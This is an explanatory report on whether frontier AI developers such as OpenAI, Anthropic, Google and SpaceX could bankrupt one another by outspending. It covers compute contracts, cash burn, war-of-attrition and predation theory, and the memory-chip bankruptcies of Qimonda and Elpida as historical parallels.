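# Outspending rivals in AI: whether it can bankrupt them, and how it affects the pace of progress

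## How AI developers spend, earn and run out of money

AI developers are the small number of companies that train general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and sell access to them. The strongest models available at any time make up the frontier, and staying there takes enormous computing power. Developers order most of that power before they know how much their customers will buy, and many pay for it with money they have raised rather than earned. By late 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, had each promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. A company in that position can fail as other businesses do, by running out of money, and a richer rival may be able to make that happen sooner.

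### Compute and how developers buy it

Compute means the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI models. A developer that owns its compute pays for the buildings and chips upfront, then mostly for electricity and upkeep. If its models sell badly, it can rent the machines to someone else. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also develops the Grok models, did this when earlier versions of Grok fell behind. According to *The Warring States Period*, an essay on competition between developers, SpaceX rented spare capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month and to Google's parent company, Alphabet, for $920 million a month.

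Developers without enough data centres of their own sign contracts to rent them from cloud providers. Anthropic's contracts last from one to twenty years, according to its prospectus, the document a company publishes before it first sells shares to the public (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic has also begun to lease whole installations for five years at a time. Its partners find the site and the power and manage the building, and Anthropic decides what goes on inside.

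Short-term rentals are flexible but expensive. According to a reader's comment under *The Warring States Period*, Alphabet rents capacity from SpaceX at about $48 billion a year per gigawatt, roughly four times the price under a normal five-year contract. The supplier can also end the rental at short notice. PitchBook (2026), an investment-data firm, noted that either side could end Anthropic's contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, and estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

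Long contracts are cheaper because they shift risk to the AI developer renting the machines. Companies that build data centres usually borrow to do so, and their lenders want to see a customer who must pay. The AI developer therefore makes a compute commitment, which means it owes the money whether or not it uses the machines. Kedrosky (2026) pointed out in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* that Anthropic cannot cancel most of its commitments. Many of its own customers, however, can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, as Herrera and Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic has tried to reduce this mismatch by offering discounts to businesses that sign for several years and promise a minimum spend.

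### A small set of accounts

Newspapers report several figures as a developer's "losses", and these can give opposite impressions of its finances. A made-up example, a developer with $100 million of sales, shows how the figures are related.

| One year, invented developer | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 |
| Inference | −40 |
| **Gross profit** | **60** |
| Training and research compute | −70 |
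| Salaries, marketing and other costs | −20 |
| **Operating loss** | **−30** |
| Interest on money in the bank | +5 |
| Rise in the value of notes owed to investors | −50 |
| **Net loss** | **−75** |
| Add back the rise in the notes (no cash moved) | +50 |
| Deposit on next year's compute | −45 |
| **Cash burn** | **−70** |

Training a model costs the same however many people use it, and the developer pays for the training before the first sale. The cost of inference, which is running the model to answer users, normally rises with use. Herrera and Kahn reported that in the first half of 2026, serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion, while compute for developing future models cost $9.7 billion.

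Gross profit is revenue less the cost of serving customers. The gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue, here 60%, so each dollar of sales leaves 60 cents to pay for training, salaries and everything else. Any shortfall is the operating loss. Reported operating results can differ, even for the same period. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an "adjusted" operating margin of 11% for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, which is a profit. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) gives an operating loss of $567 million for what appears to be the same quarter. The difference is probably because adjusted figures usually leave out pay in shares, which dilutes the owners but uses no cash.

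Developers often quote annualised revenue, which is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. In a growing company, this figure exceeds what customers have actually paid. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of the third quarter of 2026, according to a report cited in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Its revenue for that quarter was $10 billion.

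Net loss also includes items unrelated to running the business. The largest such item in the invented accounts comes from notes, which are loans that investors can turn into shares. When the company becomes more valuable, so do the notes, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss to the company. This is how Anthropic reported a net loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026 even though, by Mowshowitz's reading, its cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion. The net loss was therefore almost no guide to whether Anthropic could pay its bills.

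Cash burn is the amount by which cash spent exceeds cash received, and it determines whether a company survives. The invented developer burns $70 million. This is less than its net loss, because the rise in the notes' value added to that loss but used no cash. It is more than its operating loss, because the developer paid a deposit this year for next year's compute, and the accounts will not record that deposit as a cost until the developer uses the capacity.

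Suppose the developer ends the year with $100 million in the bank. Its runway, the time its cash would last at the present burn if it raised no more, is about seventeen months. The next year, revenue doubles to $200 million and the gross margin holds at 60%, for a gross profit of $120 million. To stay at the frontier, the developer trains a larger model for $160 million, and its other costs rise to $30 million, so it has an operating loss of $70 million. Last year's deposit covers $45 million of the compute bill, but the supplier requires a $90 million deposit for the following year. After $5 million of interest income, the burn comes to $110 million. The developer runs out of money in eleven months, even though its revenue doubled and its gross margin held.

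Weak demand is worse, and how much worse depends on the developer's contract for inference capacity. If first-year revenue is halved and the developer rents capacity by the hour, its inference cost halves too, and its operating loss grows from $30 million to $60 million. If it has committed to the capacity, that cost stays the same and the loss grows to $80 million.

In its second year, the invented developer would make an operating profit of $90 million if it stopped training. It would then depend on revenue from an ageing model until customers moved to better ones, and stopping would work only if it could get out of its contracts for training compute.

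### Four kinds of exit

"Bankrupting" a rival may mean any of four things, each with different consequences for the remaining developers. All four are exits, meaning that the rival no longer competes at the frontier as an independent company.

A company is legally insolvent when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, or when it owes more than it owns. Under Chapter 11 of the American bankruptcy code, it can keep operating while it renegotiates with its creditors. It can also ask the court to release it from contracts it no longer wants, which leaves the other party with a claim for damages. An AI developer could use this process to reduce compute commitments it cannot afford. A rival that had spent heavily to bankrupt it would then face a competitor with lower costs.

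More often, a company that expects to run out of money looks for a buyer first. In a forced sale, the buyer knows that the seller is short of time and pays less. Investors in young companies often protect themselves with a liquidation preference, the right to get their money back before other shareholders receive anything. *The Warring States Period* gives this as one reason investors still back new developers with slim chances, because they may recover their investment if the venture fails and a larger company buys it.

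A developer may merge with another company even if it isn't weak. It loses its independence, but its models may get better. DeepMind, the London developer that Demis Hassabis sold to Google, is the obvious example. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, which draws on a biography by Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman later found a backer willing to pledge $1 billion towards independence, and lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years to let them go. The attempt failed, and DeepMind now has a parent that can pay for its compute. A developer that drove a rival to sell itself to such a parent would have made its own position worse.

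The last kind of exit is retreat, in which a company stays in business but stops training leading models. It might sell smaller models, build products on other companies' models, or rent out its chips. The only sign of retreat in its accounts may be an improvement. Retreat is also the easiest exit to reverse, at least for a company with other income. SpaceX was renting its compute to competitors when it released Grok 4.5, which *The Warring States Period* judges to be short of the frontier but good enough to make the company a competitor again.

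### Losing to a capability and losing to a bill

In most discussions, competition in AI is a milestone race, won by the first developer to reach a given technical capability. That capability is usually recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that does the research needed to build better AI. *The Warring States Period* describes how the race might end: one developer reaches the milestone, its models speed up its own research, and it attracts capital and talent. The other developers lose because their models are worse, though they may still have plenty of cash.

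A developer loses a spending contest when it cannot pay what it owes, even if its models are as good as anyone's. Axios called the AI race "a financial endurance contest". A developer can lose this way before anyone reaches a milestone, or even if no decisive milestone exists. OpenAI's position in the spring of 2026 shows how loosely technical and financial success are connected. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* describes a lead that passed from OpenAI to Google and then to Anthropic within months, before a new OpenAI model returned the company to the top group on major benchmarks. The article also relays a report that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had privately questioned whether the company could pay for future compute contracts if revenue did not grow faster.

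The financial and technical contests affect each other. Investors will tolerate years of losses if they think a technical milestone is near, so that belief helps developers raise money. A developer's finances may also depend on reaching the milestone. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the business will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. If that is right, Anthropic needs to reach that milestone to pay its bills.

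The central question is whether one developer can make another run out of money by outspending it. A developer's failure alone would not prove this, because a company can run out of money on its own by ordering far too much compute. Outspending is the cause only if a rival's spending raised the failed company's costs, drew away its customers or scared off its investors. A second question, whichever companies survive, is how spending on this scale affects the speed of AI progress and whether developers release new models or hold them back.

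### Where each developer's money comes from

Since the spending contest turns on who can keep paying, the useful way to sort developers is by their source of funds.

Google, Meta and SpaceX train models inside companies with other businesses. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and SpaceX from rocket launches and satellite internet. *The Warring States Period* stresses that such companies can pay for repeated attempts to build a frontier model, so one bad model does not ruin them. Hassabis has said that DeepMind feels no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about earning money. How long these companies' AI work can continue depends less on the cash it brings in than on how long the parent's managers and shareholders will tolerate the expense. These companies still seek outside money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted in June that Google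 had announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out. SpaceX raised $75 billion that month in its initial public offering.

OpenAI depends on outside investors and is more exposed to a change in their mood than any other leading American developer. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 from Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and about two dozen others, and reportedly took in another $11 billion in November, the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion. At the start of December it was still trying to complete that round and had given investors more time. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Deutscher expected the November money to help cover its infrastructure bills until it lists its shares, which it plans to do in 2027. Borrowing is also expensive for OpenAI because,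 as Dina reported, it has no credit rating from the major agencies.

Anthropic was in much the same position until November 2026, when it sold shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the proceeds at a record $81.3 billion, while Dina gives more than $100 billion. The company already held about $131 billion at the end of June. Public shareholders have little say over how Anthropic uses the money. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven founders holds 50.1% of the general vote, so outside shareholders cannot outvote them to force a sale or a retreat. Outside shareholders can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money again.

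Some of Anthropic's rivals have a financial interest in its survival. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in it and, as Forlini reported, they also sell it compute, buy its models and compete with it. If Anthropic failed, Google would have one less competitor, but it would also lose a large cloud customer and much of the value of its stake.

The best-known Chinese developers work with much smaller sums. Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in 2026, and Zhipu later raised $4 billion in a stock sale. *The Warring States Period* reports that DeepSeek raised more than $7 billion in a private round and Moonshot raised $2 billion. Most of their models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and the American companies that host the models collect much of the income from foreign users. As a result, the Chinese developers' revenue has grown more slowly than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.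 Alibaba and ByteDance also train leading Chinese models, but they are large companies with other income, so their finances look more like Google's than DeepSeek's.

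## How a richer firm can outlast a poorer one

Google can pay for its models out of advertising income, while OpenAI depends on outside investors. Economists usually start from the war of attrition to work out whether a difference like this lets one company drive out another. In this model, each side pays to stay in a contest, and the last one left takes the prize.

### Two equal firms

*Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* (2022) traces the model to John Maynard Smith's 1974 work on conflict between animals. Economists later applied the model to companies deciding when to leave a declining industry.

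In a simple model, two identical developers each lose c dollars a year while both stay in the market. When one leaves, the other gains V, the total extra profit it will earn from then on. Neither gets back what it has already lost, so if one leaves after t years, it ends up with −ct and its rival ends up with V − ct.

Both firms cannot plan to leave on the same fixed date. If each planned to leave after three years, either could stay one day longer and take the whole prize. *The War of Attrition in the Limit of Infinitely Many Players* (2012) gives this argument in its simplest form. In a symmetric equilibrium, where both firms follow the same plan and neither would gain by changing it, each must leave at a moment the other cannot predict.

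A firm that stays one more week bears a week's share of its yearly losses, c, and wins V if its rival leaves that week. If the expected gain were larger than the cost, the firm would never leave, and if it were smaller, the firm would leave at once. An unpredictable exit makes sense only when the two are equal, which requires the rival to leave at a rate of c/V a year. *Single Equalizer Strategy with no Information Transfer for Conflict Escalation* (2017) derives the same result formally. With a constant yearly cost, the density of exit times is (c/V)·exp(−ct/V), so a firm still in the contest is as likely to leave next week as it was in the first week.

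Suppose each of two developers loses $20 billion a year and the prize is worth $200 billion. Each then leaves at a rate of 10% a year. The contest ends when either one leaves, so it ends at a rate of 20% a year and lasts five years on average. In five years the two developers lose $200 billion between them, which equals the value of the prize. Each has an even chance of winning the prize and expects to lose $100 billion, so neither gains anything on average by competing.

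Many contests turn out worse than that. About 37% last more than five years, and in those the combined losses exceed the prize. About 14% last more than ten, and in those the losses exceed twice the prize. This can happen even if no firm miscalculated. After nine years, the earlier losses can't be recovered, so a firm faces the same choice about the tenth year as it did about the first.

If each firm doubles its losses to $40 billion a year, each leaves at twice the rate and the contest shortens to two and a half years on average. The firms' combined expected loss is still $200 billion.

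However, the calculation depends on which equilibrium the firms are in. If one firm is certain that the other will never leave, it should leave immediately, and that is also an equilibrium. *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (2023) notes that wars of attrition can have a continuum of equilibria. The equilibrium with unpredictable exits also gives a strange result when the firms differ. Each firm's exit rate has to keep the other firm undecided about leaving, so if only developer A's losses rise to $40 billion, developer B becomes twice as likely to leave at any given moment. A then wins two times out of three, despite its higher costs.

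*Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* discusses 2022 work by Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon on firms that share the same information but cannot be sure of their future profits. They concluded that no attrition takes place in equilibrium, because one side gives way without a fight. Hörisch and Kirchkamp found in *Less fighting than expected* (2007) that people in experiments also fight less than the standard model predicts. The five-year average is best read as an illustration of how two sensible firms could destroy the value of a prize by fighting over it, not as a forecast.

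### When everyone can see the budgets

Both firms in the example can always pay for another week. Now suppose the poorer firm has $40 billion, enough for two years, and the richer firm has $100 billion. Suppose also that each knows how much the other has.

This can be solved by working backward from the end. After two years the poorer firm has to leave. A week before that, the richer firm needs to pay for only one more week to collect $200 billion, so it will stay, and the poorer firm's last week of spending is wasted. The poorer firm should therefore leave a week earlier. But then the week before that is wasted too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week, back to the first day. The poorer firm should therefore leave at once and keep its $40 billion, which lets the richer firm win without spending anything.

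To outlast the poorer firm, the richer one needs only enough money to cover two years and a month of losses, not $100 billion, provided that the prize is worth more to it than two years of losses. *Jump Bidding and Budget Constraints in All-Pay Auctions and Wars of Attrition* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2006) analyses contests of this kind, in which two bidders take turns to raise their bids and each knows the other's budget and how much the other values the prize. It finds that budget caps significantly affect the outcome.

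A long and ruinous contest therefore needs something that stops the poorer firm from reasoning backwards. One possibility is that the richer firm does not know how long the poorer one can last. *Financially Constrained Entry in a Game with Incomplete Information* (Benoit, 1984) models a monopolist facing a possible entrant with limited funds. In an earlier version of the model without this uncertainty, the entrant never came in. When the monopolist suspected that the entrant might have committed itself to fight until its funds ran out, entry sometimes occurred and price wars sometimes followed. The monopolist won some of these wars and gave up in others.

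A rival's suspicion that a firm will never quit can affect the rival's decisions even if it is wrong. Economists have modeled wars of attrition in which a firm faces, with some small probability, an opponent that will never leave. AI developers have given their rivals grounds for this suspicion. For example, outside shareholders cannot force Anthropic's founders to retreat, so a competitor cannot safely assume that they would stop when an ordinary company would.

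The poorer firm may also hope to raise more money. A $40 billion budget limits it to two years only if nobody adds to it, and OpenAI's budget has grown with every funding round. The reasoning is partly circular, because investors are more willing to fund a developer they expect to last, and their funding makes it more likely to last.

The poorer firm may also stay because it hopes for a breakthrough. Staying another year costs it $20 billion. If a technical advance would win it the $200 billion prize, a chance of more than 10% a year is enough to justify staying, even against a rival that will never leave. Shareholders could then rationally keep funding the firm even though it would lose on budget alone. Anthropic would be in this position if Zvi Mowshowitz is right that its prospectus makes success depend on recursive self-improvement.

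### The long purse

A firm has a long purse if it can finance losses for longer than its rival. The theory that it can use this advantage to drive the rival out goes back at least to a 1966 article by the economist Lester Telser, which *A Dynamic Model of Predation* (Rey, Spiegel and Stahl, 2025) cites. It is a theory of predation, which means giving up profit in a way that pays only because it removes a rival or keeps one from growing.

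A poorer firm may be able to survive a price war by raising money from investors. Suppose it needs $20 billion to survive and will afterwards earn profits worth $60 billion. An investor who knew this would put up the $20 billion in return for a share of the profits. The richer firm would expect this and would not start the war, because it would lose money and still have a competitor. For this reason, according to Bolton, Brodley and Riordan in *Predatory Pricing*, economists no longer accept the simple theory that a richer firm can drive out a poorer one by outlasting it, except in certain regulated industries. Having more money helps only if investors refuse to fund a rival that is worth funding.

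Investors have so far given OpenAI and Anthropic nearly all the money they sought. But both companies were growing very fast when they raised it, and the theories defending the idea that a richer firm can outlast a poorer one depend on how investors react after a disappointing year.

### Making a rival look bad to its investors

*A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1990) explains why investors might abandon a sound company. Investors cannot watch everything that managers do, so they threaten to stop funding the company if its results are poor. The threat keeps managers careful and honest, but it also gives competitors a reason to make the company's results poor.

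Bougheas and Thananittayaudom (2005) analyzed a two-period model of this kind in *Financial Predation by the ‘Weak’*. In an example with invented figures, a developer needs $10 billion from an investor at the start of each of two years. In a good year, which has an 80% chance, it takes in $40 billion. In a bad year it takes in nothing. Only the managers know which kind of year it was.

If there were only one year, the managers would always report a bad one and keep the money, so nobody would lend to them. With two years, the investor can demand $22.5 billion at the end of the first and refuse the second loan if the money doesn't arrive. The investor then breaks even. It lends $10 billion for certain and another $10 billion with 80% probability, an expected $18 billion, and its 80% chance of receiving $22.5 billion is also worth $18 billion. The managers never repay the second loan, because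 the investor has no third loan to withhold. After a good first year they make the $22.5 billion payment, because lying to avoid it would lose them a second year worth an average of $32 billion.

A competitor that knows the terms of a developer's funding can try to make the developer miss a repayment. If the competitor cuts its own prices until the developer's income in a good year falls from $40 billion to $22 billion, the developer cannot pay. The investor sees a missed payment, as it would after a bad year, and ends the funding.

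| Competitor's expected profit, $ billion | Competes normally | Forces a missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 | −5 |
| Second year | 14 | 30 |
| **Total** | **24** | **25** |

In the second year, the competitor earns $30 billion if it has the market to itself and $10 billion if it doesn't. Under normal competition it has only a 20% chance of having the market to itself, so it earns $14 billion on average. The price war costs it $15 billion in the first year and raises its second-year earnings by $16 billion over that average. If the investor had promised to fund the developer whatever happened, the competitor would have lost the $15 billion and gained nothing.

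Bolton and Scharfstein's remedy is for investors to sometimes renew funding after a missed payment. In this example, a promise to do so after slightly more than one missed payment in sixteen, chosen at random, is enough to make the price war unprofitable. But the more often the investor forgives a missed payment, the more tempting it is for managers to keep the money after a good year and report a bad one. Here the arrangement breaks down once the investor forgives more than about 27% of missed payments. Between those limits, the investor can protect the developer from its competitor and still get its money back.

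If the prize is large enough, no level of forgiveness will both deter the competitor and keep the managers repaying. If the competitor would earn $60 billion alone instead of $30 billion, the investor would have to forgive more than 62% of missed payments to deter it, and the managers would stop repaying well before that point. So the more valuable people think it is to be the last developer at the frontier, the less an investor can do to protect a company that depends on its funding.

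A company can also protect itself by staying smaller. In Bougheas and Thananittayaudom's version, the threatened firm signs a contract under which it produces so little that attacking it is no longer worthwhile. In one of their numerical examples, the firm that began as the market leader ends up producing less than its challenger. They also point out that the attacker doesn't have to be the larger company, but it needs cash of its own and a target that depends on outside funding. OpenAI's revenue would not protect it from a smaller developer with a rich parent company.

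Another defence is for a company to raise money before it needs it. According to Kjenstad and Su, empirical studies have found that companies facing a greater threat of predation hold more cash and pay lower dividends. Anthropic's large cash reserves would make it hard for a rival to exhaust its funds quickly, but that protection shrinks as Anthropic pays for the compute it has committed to buy.

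Bolton, Brodley and Riordan list conditions that must hold before anyone should suspect this sort of attack. The target must depend on outside funding, that funding must depend on its early results, and the attacker must be able to depress those results enough to endanger the funding and understand that it can. OpenAI depends on outside funding, and its rivals can read about its funding rounds in the newspapers. It is less clear that a price cut could hurt its results enough to endanger that funding. Investors in AI can look up a competitor's prices and test its models, so they can identify the cause of a shortfall more easily than a bank lending to a shop can. But knowing that a rival caused the shortfall does not tell them how long the rival will keep it up. They also cannot easily write a contract that treats such a shortfall differently, because, as Bolton and colleagues stress, a court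 would have to establish what the company would have earned otherwise.

Some evidence that a richer firm can outlast a poorer one comes from American supermarket chains that took on heavy debts in the 1980s. In cities where a rival with little debt dominated, prices fell and more of the indebted chains' stores closed, according to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare (2022).

### When the winner keeps what it built

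In the basic war of attrition, all the money spent is wasted. But a developer that spends $20 billion on data centres still has them if its rival leaves. Betto and Thomas (2023), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, analysed a "war of investment" that allows for this. Two firms each choose how much capital to invest. The capital wears out at a steady rate, and the first firm to run out has to leave. Neither makes a profit while both are competing. The winner then collects monopoly profits and keeps its remaining capital, so it gains more if the loser invested much less.

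In their worked example, each firm's strength is the value of winning divided by the rate at which capital wears out. If both firms have a strength of six, and one period is a year, the contest lasts two years on average and never more than six. If one firm's strength falls to three, that firm stays out of the contest half the time, and the average length drops to six months. Lopsided contests end quickly in this example, as they do when budgets are known, but close ones can last much longer.

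If equal firms keep the capital, they invest more until their expected gain from the contest is zero again.

Betto and Thomas's model fits spending on compute better than a model that treats all spending as wasted, especially for developers that own their machines. If OpenAI left the frontier, Google could use its existing chips to serve OpenAI's former customers. Even a developer that fell behind could earn something from its equipment, as SpaceX did by renting it out. The model assumes that the loser recovers nothing, so it overstates the cost of losing for a company like SpaceX. Being able to recover some of its spending after losing should make a developer more willing to invest in the first place.

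The theoretical model fits rented compute less closely. Rented time is gone once the developer has used it, so only the unexpired part of the contract remains at the end of the contest. That part is valuable if compute prices have risen since the developer signed, and a burden if they have fallen. Money spent on training leaves behind an AI model, which also loses value as newer ones appear. Chips age quickly, which in the theoretical model reduces both firms' strength and shortens the contest.

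Betto and Thomas also found that the firm with higher costs can come out ahead. In one example, it pays more than its opponent at every level of effort, but once effort is high, each additional unit costs it less than it costs the opponent. It therefore competes hard at high levels of effort, which reduces the value of the prize so much that the lower-cost firm loses interest. A compute commitment may have a similar effect. A developer with a large committed bill saves little by leaving, so a rival that hopes to push it out must expect it to stay longer. The rival would also have to consider how much of the market's profit would remain after the fight.

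Experiments give another reason to expect heavy spending. Hörisch and Kirchkamp's subjects bid more than theory predicts when everyone had to pay their full bid, win or lose. They gave up too early in wars of attrition, where the winner pays only for as long as the loser held out. Ordering years of compute in advance looks more like the first situation, though students bidding in a laboratory are weak evidence about boards and investors.

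### Why not just buy the rival?

In *Predatory Price Cutting* (1958), the economist John McGee argued that predation rarely makes sense. He examined the trial record of Standard Oil, the refining company that American courts broke up in 1911, and found that it had bought its competitors, with little sign that it had ruined them by selling below cost. Dalton and Esposito (2007), who re-examined the record in *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil*, wrote that McGee's article had "an astonishing influence" on American antitrust policy.

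Most of the argument is about costs. A firm that sells below cost loses money on every sale, and the bigger firm makes more sales. If it has 75% of the market and the same costs as its competitors, it loses about three times as much as all of them together. They can shut down for a while, leave it to bear the losses, and come back when prices rise. If they go bankrupt, somebody will buy their plants and restart them. Their skilled staff will also still be around, and McGee thought it hard to keep such people from competing except by employing them or sharing the profits with them. A firm that buys its rivals instead avoids these problems. It can offer their owners part of the monopoly profit, which begins immediately.

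How well this applies to AI depends on what developers spend money on. If a developer sells access to its models below the cost of running them, McGee's argument applies, and the developer with the most users loses the most. Training costs don't rise with the number of users, so a large developer can spread them over more customers and outspend a small one on research without losing more per customer.

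A developer also cannot easily close for a year and return, because it still has to pay for compute while its models become outdated and its researchers take other jobs. But those researchers are also the strongest part of McGee's case in AI. The winner of a spending contest cannot stop them from founding another company, and they may not want to work for a firm that tried to ruin their employer.

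McGee's comparison assumes that the law allows a firm to buy its rival, which may not be the case. It also assumes that the rival sells for little more than its assets would be worth in a competitive market, but investors were reportedly valuing OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November 2026. At that price, years of losses could cost less than the purchase. A buyer might even take losses to bring down the rival's sale price. McGee doubted that this would work, since owners who know that low product prices are temporary have no reason to sell the company cheaply. But the owners must be able to wait for prices to recover, and a developer with eleven months of cash cannot wait long.

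Fighting one rival can also deter others. Kreps and Wilson (1982) showed that if competitors see even a slight chance that a company enjoys a fight, it is profitable for the company to fight almost every challenger in a long series. It loses money in those fights but gains a reputation that keeps later challengers away. This strategy is more useful to a company that repeatedly meets new challengers, as Google does across its many businesses, than to one that expects a single decisive contest.

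As for the idle plants, Bolton and colleagues replied that whoever buys a failed company's assets may not get enough of them to compete at a workable scale, and will have the same trouble convincing investors that another attack isn't coming. McGee would still have a point if entry were easy. In a model by Rey and colleagues, an established company faces a possible new rival each year and can drive out any that enters by fighting for a year. It gives up profit during the fight in return for extra profit in each year it is alone. Suppose being alone is worth an extra $20 billion a year, and the company values next year's money at 90% of this year's. If one fight scares off everyone else for good, it is worth sacrificing up to $180 billion. If there is instead an even chance of a newcomer in each year the company is alone, each fight is worth only about $16 billion.

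Both outcomes also depend on what rivals expect. A newcomer leaves if it expects the fighting to continue, but it may stay if it thinks the fighting will soon stop, which makes the attack pointless. At the AI frontier, developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot would take some of the customers of any company that failed. The attacker would therefore struggle to earn back what it spent (recoupment) unless those developers also dropped out or customers would not use their models.

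Unlike Standard Oil in 1880, which had no equals, a frontier AI developer that drove out a rival would have to share the gains with others. Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX would all pick up customers if Google spent $40 billion driving out OpenAI, so each rich developer would prefer that another bear the expense. If Google captured only a third of a $200 billion prize, it would gain about $67 billion, and the contest would stop being worthwhile after little more than three years of losing $20 billion a year.

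### Would the spending pay if the rival stayed?

A company can ruin a competitor without predatory intent, simply by building a better product. To distinguish predation from ordinary competition, economists ask whether the spending would still be worthwhile if the rival stayed in business and competed as before. Bolton and colleagues likewise define a predatory price as one that maximises profit only because of its effect on competition. Rey and colleagues describe several related "sacrifice tests", which separate the profit a company gives up to exclude a rival from the profit it gives up to lower its own costs.

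Suppose a developer spends an extra $20 billion on a new model. If the model would bring in $25 billion of additional profit with the rival still in the market, the spending pays for itself and counts as ordinary competition, even if the rival goes bankrupt the following month. If the model would bring in only $12 billion with the rival there but $40 billion with the rival gone, the spending would be predation, because it pays for itself only if the rival has at least a 29% chance of leaving.

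A company that sells at a loss may not be trying to drive out its rivals. It may want to persuade people to try a new product, learn how to make it more cheaply, or attract enough users to make the product more useful to each of them. Each of these strategies can be profitable even if no rival leaves the market, and each is plausible for a developer that gives away a chatbot. In Rey and colleagues' model, a company can sometimes keep rivals out even while charging more than its costs.

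The test requires estimating what the new model would earn if the rival stayed in the market, but it doesn't require knowing what executives intended. For an AI developer, the model's earnings depend largely on how many months it sells well before a newer one replaces it.

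## Evidence from memory chips, ride-hailing and other industries

Companies have tried to outlast each other in many industries, and some of the losers ran out of money. The closest parallel to AI is probably the memory-chip industry, where companies also order expensive equipment long before they know what its output will earn.

### Two bankruptcies in memory chips

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the working memory in computers and phones. Customers can usually swap one maker's chips for another's, and they trade on a spot market that Computerworld compared to the markets for oil and wheat. A maker therefore can't charge much more than its rivals. It has to keep its costs as low as theirs, which means paying for new production equipment every few years, whether or not the last generation made money.

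In the 1980s Japanese companies held nearly 90% of the market for DRAM, a type of memory chip. By the late 1990s Samsung of South Korea had taken it from them through "concentrated investment", according to The Shashi's *Elpida Memory*, a company history. Samsung had a reputation for building new production lines during downturns, when other makers were cutting back. The extra output helped hold down the prices that competitors short of cash could charge, and the new lines gave Samsung cheaper production when prices recovered. Fujitsu and Toshiba left the business. NEC and Hitachi combined their DRAM operations to form Elpida, which started with about 15% of the market and had lost more than half of that share by early 2003.

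Another glut began in 2007. The price of a given amount of DRAM normally fell by about 30% a year as manufacturing improved, but it fell by 51% in 2007 and 53% in 2008, according to an analysis by the market research firm iSuppli in Evertiq. Memory that cost $100 in 2006 therefore cost about $23 in 2008, instead of the $49 it would have cost after two normal years. The industry's revenue fell by only 20% in 2008, so makers must have sold about 70% more memory than the year before. Digital Trends' *Memory Maker Qimonda Declares Bankruptcy* reported that they were producing so much that prices stayed near or below the cost of manufacturing for most of the year.

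Qimonda, a German memory-chip maker, filed for insolvency in January 2009. Seven months earlier it had held €630 million in cash, about as much as Elpida or South Korea's Hynix, but iSuppli judged that it was spending the money much faster. Its factories were small, and its manufacturing process had reached its limits before a replacement was ready, so its chips cost more to make. In a statement carried by Evertiq, Qimonda blamed falling prices and the loss of access to capital markets, and said it had been unable to make investments it needed to become more productive.

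A month before its insolvency, Qimonda seemed to have secured a rescue. The state of Saxony, Qimonda's parent company Infineon and a Portuguese bank had agreed to provide a total of €325 million, according to IEEE Spectrum. Qimonda then turned out to need another €300 million. Saxony refused to pay more, and talks with the federal government failed, DW's *Qimonda Insolvency* (2009) reported.

Elpida got more help. In 2009 a Japanese state bank invested ¥30 billion (about $375 million) in it, and other banks made large loans (The Register, 2012). It still filed for bankruptcy in February 2012 with debts of ¥448 billion ($5.5 billion), then the largest failure of a Japanese manufacturer. *Japanese Chipmaker Elpida Files for Bankruptcy* (Tech Wire Asia, 2012) attributes the failure to falling prices, competition from Samsung, and floods in Thailand that had reduced demand. Elpida's chief executive,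 Yukio Sakamoto, cited the strong yen, which made it hard to match competitors' prices (De Maesschalck, *Elpida Memory files for bankruptcy*, 2012).

State support kept Elpida going for about three years without making it competitive. It probably also prolonged the glut, because factories that might have closed stayed open. In the same period, Taiwan's government planned to offer Taiwanese DRAM makers NT$200 billion, about $6 billion. A company trying to drive its rivals out of business would therefore also have had to outlast the support of several governments.

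Accounts differ on how far rivals were to blame. *Elpida files for bankruptcy protection after bailout fails* quotes an analyst who said that "predator strategies" by the market leaders had destroyed Elpida. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, since iSuppli attributed the glut to overbuilding across the whole industry, and Samsung itself reported losses as Qimonda failed, according to CDRinfo's *Qimonda Files For Insolvency, Samsung Posts Losses* (2009). New factories made Samsung's chips cheaper, so they could have been worth building even if both rivals had survived.

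Qimonda's failure was also worth little to any one competitor, because its own factories made only about 5% of the world's DRAM and every surviving maker would share the benefit. iSuppli expected the failure to lower the growth in supply in 2009 from 35% to a little under 30%.

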